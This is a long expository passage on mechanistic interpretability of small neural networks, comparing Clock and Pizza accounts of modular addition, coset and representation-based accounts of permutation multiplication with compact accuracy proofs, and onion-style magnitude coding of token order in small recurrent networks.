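To compare many networks, the team introduced the phase alignment distribution. They trained a network from a random starting point, picked one of its neurons at random, and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. Repeating this gave a map of where neurons peak. A neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal, where a = b. They made a second map from each neuron's centre of mass, the average position of its activity.

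The sample size is unclear. The main text seems to give a total of 703 networks across the four designs, but two appendices give 703 networks of each design, or 2,812 altogether. The larger number is more plausible because 703 networks can't be split evenly among four designs and the paper elsewhere mentions thousands of networks.

To compare the maps, the team used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Between constant and ordinary attention, the main text reports distances of 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres of mass. The appendix gives somewhat larger values for the same comparison, along with the other pairs of designs:

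| Designs compared | Peaks | Centres of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.0338 | 0.0210 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.0968 | 0.0583 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.1239 | 0.0689 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.1723 | 0.1947 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.2889 | 0.2614 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair with either set of numbers, but statistical tests still distinguished them on both maps. The team trained the two kinds with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, so some of the remaining difference may not be due to attention.

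For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identified shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These are 1, 0, 0 for a disc; 1, 1, 0 for a circle; and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. Across 100 random starts per model, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, then discs or circles in later layers and the logits. Side-by-side networks went straight from a torus to a circle. The method can miss small holes, and every disc in the logits that the team checked by hand was a ring with a narrow hole.

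### From the disc to the answer

A shared first-layer disc is evidence against a sharp divide, but it doesn't show which algorithm the whole network runs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define the Clock strictly, requiring the attention layer itself to output the summed angle. We would expect a disc at the entrance to the MLP at the three frequencies where Nanda and colleagues' attention heads did not multiply.

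The disc also doesn't show what later neurons do with the midpoint. They could double its angle and keep its distance from the centre as a factor, which produces the Pizza's logits, or they could even out that distance, which produces the Clock's.

Yip and colleagues worked out how a ReLU layer does the doubling in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied constant-attention networks that add modulo 59. If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ, and the phases within a frequency group are spread fairly evenly round the circle. With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, and leaving aside the distance factor, each neuron adds to the logit of c an amount proportional to

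ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

One such term is a poor guide to the answer. But summing over many evenly spaced phases approximates an integral over a full turn, whose exact value is

(2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron acts like a thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights sets the width. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum of the neurons differed from the integral by only 3 to 5% on average. They also proved from the weights, without running every input, that the error was at most 48 to 70% of the integral's average size. That bound is loose, but it shows that the explanation captures something about the weights and doesn't just restate the outputs.

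Part of this complexity comes from ReLU. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network that uses sine instead of ReLU can do modular addition exactly with two hidden neurons.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variance in the whole network's logits and the Pizza's only 86%, even though constant attention cannot do the multiplication the Clock needs. This happened because most neurons also had a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency, which contributes the same correction as Zhong and colleagues' accompanying pizzas. If the correction is half as strong as the main term, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the Pizza's factor alone runs from 0 to 1. The logits then hardly depend on the distance between a and b, so they look like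 the Clock's. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of ReLU, which removes the correction, the Pizza's formula explained 99% and the Clock's 85%.

Zhong and colleagues got a clear result in favour of the Pizza because they tested Model A one circle at a time, without the partner circles. The finding also weakens the argument that the original network of Nanda and colleagues used the Clock because the Clock's formula closely fitted the logits. A network that cannot multiply its inputs in the attention layer can reach a 98% fit, so a good fit is not enough to show how a network computes its logits.

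### The older measures, repeated

Two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, had distinguished Zhong and colleagues' two example networks, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both for their own networks. For gradient symmetricity they used all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c instead of a small sample. Networks that add the embeddings and networks that place them side by side fell at nearly opposite extremes. Ordinary-attention networks spread widely between those extremes and overlapped with constant-attention ones. Neither measure always distinguished the two kinds of transformer.

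The team's own figures don't support its conclusion that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure. On gradient symmetricity, the discrepancy between constant and ordinary attention is 0.775, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. On distance irrelevance it is 0.208, a moderate one. The two are still closer to each other than to either attention-free design.

The overlap is weak evidence against Zhong and colleagues, because they did not claim that a network's design determines its algorithm. They had already found the Pizza algorithm in a network with ordinary attention. A gap in gradient symmetricity also doesn't prove that there are two algorithms. Ordinary attention can respond to small changes in the embeddings, which affects the score, even if its outputs on the task's own inputs lie close to a disc.

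### Does the Clock occur in practice?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", but in another appendix they report that some first-layer neurons in ordinary-attention networks combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b at the same frequency. They describe attention in these networks as a non-linearity too weak to give every neuron the second wave. These neurons therefore do a small amount of the Clock's multiplication where, according to the theorem, there should be none. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, is more moderate. It reports that both designs contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits.

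The phase alignment distribution is poorly suited to finding such mixtures, because it records only where a neuron peaks. If a neuron has equal phases φ, adding a wave in a + b with phase 2φ leaves it on the diagonal however strong the added wave is, because all three waves peak at the same point. The evidence makes it unlikely that many of these networks compute the summed angle by attention alone, but it does not rule out networks in which attention does part of the multiplying.

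Later papers still use the older labels. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes the Clock and the Pizza as alternative algorithms and also cites the unifying account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds on the standard transformer and assumes it runs the Clock. Both papers use the labels as background, so they are evidence that the field has not settled on one description, but not that either description is correct.

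### Why training produces these waves

Work on training dynamics has added support for what these studies agree on. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained an attention-free network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. It showed the pattern Yip and colleagues had found in transformers: one dominant frequency per neuron, output phases at twice the input phases, and phases spread evenly within each group. They describe the result as majority voting, in which the errors of individual neurons cancel. Their mathematical analysis, mainly of neurons that square their input, shows that the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned in each neuron outgrows the others during training. This would explain why the frequencies differ from one run to the next.

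That analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead derived the waves from statistics of the training examples. Their network has separate weights for a and b, and training pushes the output phase towards the sum of the two input phases. Doubling is the special case where the input phases are equal, so the same rule covers discs and tori. Neurons that grow too slowly to overcome weight decay shrink towards zero, and the rest develop a dominant frequency.

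The order in which the layers become organised may matter too. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that the output weights form a circle first and then pull the embeddings into the same plane. However, their theory starts from a network with a single circle, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely learn just one frequency. All three studies help to explain why simple neurons are so common, but they analyse networks without attention, so they can't show how much multiplication ordinary attention adds.

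### Many networks or one

Researchers needed a large sample of networks to find that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and that first-layer discs are typical of both kinds of transformer. A large sample also lets them measure how often an explanation fails. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. Of those 100, 78 had closely doubled phases at every frequency, and 54 passed a check for evenly spread phases. The numerical integration account therefore describes many networks well, but not all of them.

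The average map of peaks can also hide exceptions, since it would barely change if one ordinary-attention network in twenty ran a true Clock. Maps of peaks and counts of holes describe a network's activity, but they don't show which parts of it the answer depends on. To find that out, researchers have to trace weights and intervene in individual networks, as Nanda and colleagues did.

Researchers could test the dispute by combining the two approaches. They could take a large set of trained ordinary-attention networks and fix each head's attention weights at their average values, changing nothing else. If accuracy and logits barely changed in almost all of them, the multiplication in attention would be incidental, and one algorithm would describe both designs. If many networks failed, or their logits began to depend strongly on the distance between a and b, those networks would be using attention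 for something that a constant-attention network must do another way.

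## Multiplying permutations: rival explanations turned into proofs

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the same set. How you bracket a longer combination must not affect the result. One element must leave any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects, also form a group. Combining two permutations means carrying out one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

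Three teams trained the same kind of small network to combine permutations of five objects. The first two disagreed about which algorithm the networks run. The third found a structure that accounts for both teams' observations, then used it to prove how accurate particular networks are.

### The six permutations of a triangle

The corners of a triangle can change places in six ways, and each one is a movement that lands the triangle on itself.

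| Corners 1, 2, 3 move to | Movement | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | reflection | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | reflection | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | reflection | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | turn by a third | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | turn by two thirds | −1 |

A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement. If xy means "first y, then x", multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. Such an assignment of matrices is called a representation, and ρ(x) is the matrix for x. This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones. The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest for the movement that changes nothing.

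A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the two permutations that leave corner 1 in place. Combining each of them with the same permutation gives a coset. Depending on the order of combination, the cosets sort the six permutations either by where corner 1 goes or by which corner arrives at place 1.

Each of the six matrices permutes the three arrows that run from the triangle's centre to its corners. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) call a set of vectors with this property a ρ-set.

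Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. The counterpart of the triangle is a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. The 4 × 4 matrices that shuffle these arrows form the standard representation. The one-dimensional sign representation gives +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

The networks had one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons, and trained on 40% of the pairs. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer z. Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe a neuron completely.

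### The first explanation: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, took the Clock as their model. They proposed that the embeddings hold ρ(x) and ρ(y), that the hidden layer multiplies the two matrices, and that the output weights compare the product with each candidate:

logit of z = trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹) = trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹)

When z = xy, the last matrix is the identity, so the right answer gets the highest logit. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(x + y − z)), which is the Clock's formula.

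Much of their evidence came from one network. The traces of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation cut the loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign. Each hidden neuron served at most one representation, with 119 for the standard, seven for the sign and two always off.

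Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard matrix of xy from the hidden activity almost exactly. Removing the directions that encoded it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that comes from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

These results show that the hidden layer contains information about the product and that the answer depends on it. They don't show that the neurons multiply matrices to get it. Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication in full only for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers, s and t, each 1 or −1:

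2st = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)

They expected larger matrices to work similarly but did not trace the steps through the neurons. They also noticed that the embeddings, when plotted, fell into clusters that were cosets. Because the plotting method is partly random, they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

### The second explanation: ruling out answers

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) presented the cosets as their main finding in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, then examined each neuron's values before ReLU. Most neurons took only a few distinct values, and permutations in the same coset shared a value.

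Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves object i to place j. That happens when y moves i to some place k and x moves whatever is at k to j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the number from x is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place x moves to j. The number from y depends on where y moves i, and each place has the same value as for x but with the opposite sign, so the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match.

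Of the 25 combinations, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative sum. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and its output weights favour answers that do not move i to j. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to cover those cases. Neurons for all 25 choices of i and j can together rule out every answer but one.

Stander and colleagues then removed the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

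They rejected the first explanation partly because, except for the sign representation, they could find neither the representation's matrices in the embeddings nor any matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. They found that the weights concentrated on particular representations, but attributed this to the cosets. They also proved that counting the cosets shared by xy and z can produce logits that correlate with the traces, so the match between logits and traces doesn't show which explanation is right.

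The output weights gave more direct evidence. Neurons that tested for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.814. Among neurons whose subgroups differed only by a relabelling of the objects, the correlation was −0.002, even though such neurons often shared a representation. This fits an algorithm organised around cosets better than one organised around whole matrices.

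Their interventions turned out to be less telling. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the whole group and the single element 0, so a coset circuit cannot work there. (The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues are a looser notion and do not require subgroups.) The average accuracies over 128 runs of each task moved in the same directions:

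| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 0% |
| Use absolute values instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

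Replacing ReLUs with absolute values lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues had considered especially hard to reconcile with matrix multiplication. But ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|. If the t terms cancel across neurons, switching to absolute values doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it.

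### A structure behind both accounts

Wu and colleagues looked at exactly which mixture of matrix entries each neuron used. They found that the networks contain several circuits of the form

logit of z = −Σ (u · ρ(z)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(x)d − d · ρ(y)v)

where the sum runs over all pairs of arrows u and v in a ρ-set, and the dot multiplies two vectors to give a number. Each pair has its own neuron, or several neurons that share the work, while the direction d is the same throughout the circuit.

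Take the neuron for which u points to place j and v points to place i.

- The term u · ρ(x)d measures one arrow along d. It is the arrow to the place from which x fills j, so permutations in the same coset give the same number.
- The term d · ρ(y)v measures the arrow to the place where y sends i.
- If xy moves i to j, these are the same arrow. The difference is zero and the neuron stays silent.
- The factor u · ρ(z)v is largest for candidates that move i to j. Because of the minus sign in front, a firing neuron counts against those candidates.

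The neuron therefore rules out answers as Stander and colleagues described, using numbers from the representation that Chughtai and colleagues identified. Wu and colleagues proved that any list of weights that is constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation must come from a ρ-set in this way. Both earlier teams had missed that the neurons share d and together cover every pair of arrows.

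This arrangement makes the logit depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how far z is from the right answer. Wu and colleagues call the property bi-equivariance. The triangle gives a small example. Let the arrows have length 1, and choose d so that they measure 1, 0 and −1 along it. Whatever x and y are, the six candidates then get these scores:

| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | Score from the circuit | Score from the trace |
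|---|---|---|
| No change (the right answer) | 2 | 2 |
| Swaps the arrows measuring 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swaps the arrows measuring 0 and −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swaps the arrows measuring 1 and −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Turns by a third | −1 | −1 |
| Turns by two thirds | −1 | −1 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, so the traces explain 80% of the variance in the scores of a circuit that never multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y). We should expect either algorithm to produce a good fit to the traces, like the one Chughtai and colleagues found.

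The new account also explained why, in the first study, the standard four-dimensional representation appeared much more often than the same representation multiplied by the sign, although their matrices are the same size. The second representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors instead of five, so a full circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later supported parts of this picture in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied networks whose neurons square their input and proved that, for any finite group, an idealised training process almost surely leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation (or a pair of complex conjugates), with two fixed vectors extracting one number from each matrix, as u and d do above. But for groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the theorem describes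 neurons one at a time and does not explain why they would cover every pair in a ρ-set.

Predicting which representations a network will learn is harder. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), they vary with the random starting point, and researchers still discover them only after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, narrowed the options in advance. From the multiplication table for permutations of five objects, they calculated that the smallest sufficient option is one of the two four-dimensional representations. When they confined a network to the directions of such a representation, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. This confirms that the representations matter, as all three teams' findings imply, but it doesn't test what the neurons do with them.

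### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than testing every input. Gross and colleagues had introduced such guarantees, called compact proofs, using networks that find the largest of four numbers.

The program that produces the guarantee takes the network's weights and a set of labels that assign each neuron to a representation and a pair of arrows. It then works in four steps.

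1. It builds an idealised network that follows the circuit formula exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. Bi-equivariance makes this gap the same for every input pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it uses the differences between the two sets of weights to bound how much of that gap the real network could lose.
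4. It counts the pairs for which the possible loss is smaller than the margin. The real network must get all of these right.

In the triangle example, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If every logit of the real network is within 0.7 of its ideal value, the right answer's logit can drop by at most 0.7 and a wrong answer's can rise by at most 0.7. The margin then shrinks by at most 1.4, so the right answer stays ahead. If the logits are only known to be within 0.8, the margin could shrink by 1.6, and the program can't guarantee the answer.

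Mistaken labels lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot make the guarantee false. They produce an idealised network that matches the real one poorly, which makes the bound in the third step large. This matters because finding the labels was the most fragile part of the work. Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee.

With m neurons and n group elements, trying every pair takes time proportional to mn³, and the new program takes time proportional to mn². For permutations of five objects, trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and the new program took 0.75, making the proof about three times faster. These times exclude the search for labels, so the speedup measures how much the explanation compresses the network, not a practical saving.

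### What the guarantees cover

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. Tested on every pair of permutations, the networks averaged 100% accuracy. The ρ-set program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of them.

A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset account does not specify which values a neuron should take on its cosets, and it constrains the output weights only loosely, so the program had to assume the worst case for both. The first explanation offered no shortcut either, because it left the ReLU step unexplained.

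The 55% of networks without a 95% guarantee were still accurate. Inspection showed that 45% of all the networks departed from the ρ-set account. In some, d varied from neuron to neuron, and in others the neurons left out some pairs of arrows. The remaining 10% or so fitted the account, but not closely enough for a 95% guarantee. The average guarantee across all the networks that fitted was 91.7%.

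The networks in which d varied tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. For the networks with missing pairs, Wu and colleagues suspect that a partial sum approximates the full one, much as neurons approximate an integral in modular addition. Networks departed from the ρ-set account about as often for permutations of four objects (48%) and more often for the even permutations of five (78%). The account therefore explains some networks well but is incomplete for many others. All the networks Wu and colleagues examined showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so finding those patterns isn't enough to show that a network contains a complete ρ-set circuit.

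The failures were useful because they led Wu and colleagues to look for the networks they did not understand. But a failed bound does not prove an explanation false. The program may overestimate how far the real network could differ from the ideal, or the explanation may be correct but too incomplete to support a proof. The coset account got 0% even though its central observation, that neurons are constant on cosets, held in every network. The result also depends on which quantity is bounded. With the same networks and explanation, Wu and colleagues got no meaningful result when they tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy.

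## Recurrent networks that store order by magnitude

The disputes about addition and permutations were mostly about how a network computes with its numbers, and less about how it stores them. The Clock and the Pizza both place each number on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so two fixed directions in the network's activity are enough to find it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) report a case where the storage itself was surprising. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens, and in the smallest ones they could not find any set of directions that held, say, the third token.

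### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions in the space of their activity. If a network has a direction for "French", the extent of its activity along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding activity along that direction should push the output towards French. A concept with many possible values, such as which of 30 tokens came third, may need a small set of directions, called a linear subspace.

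The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that networks store some concepts linearly, and a strong form, that they store all concepts linearly. One clear counterexample refutes the strong form, but none can refute the weak form because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, its defenders can always reply that the concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it. Linear probes and swaps of a subspace between two runs both depend on it.

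### The repeat task

The network reads a list of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30, with repeats allowed. It then reads a marker that means "now repeat" and has to output the same tokens in the same order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input. When the network reaches the marker, its only record of the list is its hidden state, so this one vector must hold up to nine tokens and their order.

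Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units, or GRUs, because a GRU has a single state vector to alter, while the more widely used LSTM has two. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, and blends it into the state h:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × uₜ

The update gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A gate value of 1 replaces the channel's old value with the new one, and a gate value of 0 leaves the old value unchanged.

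The team trained five networks of each size, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million lists. Those with 128 or more channels repeated practically every test list without a mistake. Networks with 64 channels got 97% of the lists entirely right, and those with 48 got 95%. All of them had therefore learned some way to store order.

### A subspace for each position

The tidy explanation is that each position in the list has its own linear subspace. This was the team's starting hypothesis rather than an earlier paper's finding, so the same study reports both its failure and the explanation that replaced it.

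To look for the subspaces, Csordás and colleagues froze each trained network and learned a rotation of its final state. They also learned which position, if any, to assign each rotated direction to. Unassigned directions could hold other information, such as the length of the list. If the rotation and assignment are right, copying a position's subspace from one run to another should move only the token at that position. Suppose a network reads f, a, g, b in one run and c, h, d, k in another. If we copy the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first, the network should output c, a, d, b.

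These swaps worked essentially every time at size 1,024 and 91% of the time at size 512, which is good evidence that the largest networks store each position separately. The success rate was 18% at size 256 and close to zero in smaller networks.

### A subspace for each pair

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the list c, a, d, b, it would store "c then a", "a then d" and "d then b". After outputting a, it would find the pair that begins with a and output d. Pairs are ambiguous when a token occurs twice with different successors. The networks could repeat such lists, so they would have needed a further mechanism.

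Most tokens belong to two pairs, so changing one token means swapping two subspaces, and the neighbouring tokens in the two runs have to match. Swapping pairs worked 97% of the time at size 256 and 54% at size 128, but only 1% at sizes 64 and 48. The paper's introduction counts the networks of size 128 among those with linear storage, which is generous because almost half the swaps failed.

The two sets of success rates are not strictly comparable, because the single-position test replaced about half the tokens in a list at once and the pair test replaced only one. But the smallest networks failed the pair test almost completely, even though it was easier.

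Csordás and colleagues tested whether the search was too weak to find subspaces in a small state. They trained networks that received a blank token at every step of the repetition instead of their own last output. With 64 channels, these networks learned the task perfectly and swapping pairs worked 95% of the time, so the search can succeed at that size when there are subspaces to find. The test is less informative at 48 channels, where the networks performed poorly on the task and pair swaps worked only 18% of the time.

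### What the gates revealed

The team arrived at its third hypothesis by plotting the update gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates closed sharply and at different times. Once a channel's gate closed, the channel kept its value, so different groups of channels preserved different parts of the list. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together.

A simplified calculation shows what gradual closing does. Let the gates be at 1 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and suppose that each candidate vector depends only on the current token. After the second step, the state is 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂. After the third it is

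0.99 × (0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂) + 0.01u₃ = 0.891u₁ + 0.099u₂ + 0.01u₃

The third hypothesis was that the small networks record a token's position in the length of its vector. The vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs in the list, but each token's vector is about a tenth as long as the one before it. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

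### Peeling a list by hand

Two tokens and three positions are enough to show the procedure. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list b, a, a becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1)

To repeat the list, the network outputs the token that dominates the state, subtracts it at the scale of its position, and looks again.

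| State | Dominant token | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (0.11, 1) | b | 1 × b = (0, 1) |
| (0.11, 0) | a | 0.1 × a = (0.1, 0) |
| (0.01, 0) | a | 0.01 × a = (0.01, 0) |
| (0, 0) | none | nothing |

The network can subtract the right token because it receives its own last output as input.

The first token is also easy to read without peeling. It is a if the first coordinate is above 0.5, and b otherwise. No such threshold exists for the second token:

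| First coordinate | Lists | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01 | b, b, b and b, b, a | b |
| 0.10 or 0.11 | b, a, b and b, a, a | a |
| 1.00 or 1.01 | a, b, b and a, b, a | b |
| 1.10 or 1.11 | a, a, b and a, a, a | a |

As the first coordinate rises, the second token changes from b to a, back to b and then to a again, so any single cut-off puts some lists on the wrong side. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of both coordinates with a threshold, has the same problem. In a list of three tokens the two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so any weighted sum either stays constant or moves steadily in one direction as the first coordinate rises.

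The scales have to shrink fast enough for each token to outweigh all the later ones combined, which is guaranteed if each scale is less than half the previous one. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with a fixed ratio of 0.4, in which only the token embeddings and the output layer could learn. It adds tokens at shrinking scales while reading the list and subtracts them at the same scales while repeating it. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy on held-out lists. This shows that the scheme is sufficient for the task, but not that GRUs use it.

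An onion code also changes the steps of the computation. A network with a subspace for each position could read the third token directly, but a network with an onion code has to process the first two tokens first.

### Editing a stored token

If a GRU stores its list this way, it should be possible to replace a token by adding a suitably scaled difference between two vectors. To change the token in position j, Csordás and colleagues computed

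new state = old state + s × (E[new token] − E[old token]), where s = gγʲ + βj + b

The researchers kept the GRU frozen and learned one vector E for each token and four scaling numbers (g, γ, β and b) for each channel. The main term, gγʲ, shrinks by a factor of γ with each position j when γ is between 0 and 1.

In the example, g = 10, γ = 0.1, and β and b are zero, so the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Changing the second token of b, a, a from a to b means adding 0.1 × (−1, 1) to the sequence's code, (0.11, 1). The result is (0.01, 1.1), the code for b, b, a.

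The full results, averaged over five networks of each size, are as follows:

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the list without a mistake | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap subspaces for single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap subspaces for pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

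At size 64, the onion edit produced exactly the intended list 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the pair swap. The comparison is fair because both change one token at a time. The scaling is essential, since accuracy fell to 21% when the team fixed γ and β at 1, which prevented the edit from learning how strength changes with position.

A subspace swap copies activity that the network produced on another list, whereas the onion edit adds vectors that the researchers trained for the purpose. Csordás and colleagues show that their edit is equivalent to a swap carried out in the onion code's terms, but they acknowledge that the meaning of those terms comes from the learned vectors and not from the network's run on the other list.

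This would be a serious weakness if the edit could take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that flexible non-linear maps can score almost perfectly even on networks that have not yet learned their task. The onion formula is much more restricted. At size 64 it has 30 token vectors and 256 scaling numbers, and each token vector must work in all nine positions.

### Reading the list with probes

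Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the whole list from the final state. A linear probe and a multilayer probe each predicted all the positions at once. The onion probe worked like the procedure above. A small classifier predicted the dominant token, and the probe subtracted that token's scaled vector before classifying what remained. The other two probes were GRUs that output the list step by step, and only one of them received its own last output at each step.

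The table gives the results at size 64 for the original networks and for those that repeated the list without feedback, along with the interventions on both.

| Test at size 64 | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single positions | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Swap subspaces for pairs | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
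| Multilayer probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU probe, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU probe, feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The multilayer probe can compute non-linear functions, but it recovered only 4% of the lists from the original networks, which suggests that linearity was not the only obstacle. The GRU probe without feedback worked step by step but recovered only 25%. The two successful probes both used each decoded token to help find the next one.

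The paper's conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation is too strong as a general claim, because a large enough network could in principle do all the subtractions internally. The probes show that ordinary training did not find such a solution at this size. At size 128, where the storage may be partly linear, the GRU probe without feedback recovered 86% of the lists.

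The failed probes did not mean that the information was missing, since the same 64-channel networks repeated 97% of the lists perfectly.

The onion probe's success is weak evidence by itself, because the probe did just as well on the networks trained without feedback. The best evidence comes from the interventions. The onion edit works in networks trained with feedback, where the pair swap fails, but it fails more often than not in networks trained without feedback, where the pair swap works. A method that was merely flexible, or merely too weak, would probably not produce that pattern.

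Csordás and colleagues inferred that the network subtracts each token during the repetition, but they did not trace the weights that would do this. Feeding the network a wrong token at that stage would test the inference directly. In the example, a network that had just output b but received a would subtract (1, 0) from (0.11, 1). The state would become (−0.89, 1), b would still dominate, and the network would output b again. A network that did not subtract its input would not be expected to make this particular mistake.

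### Why small networks use the code

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of space. If each combination of token and position needed its own direction, a network would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions in 48 or 64 channels. With an onion code it needs only 30 directions, each used at different scales.

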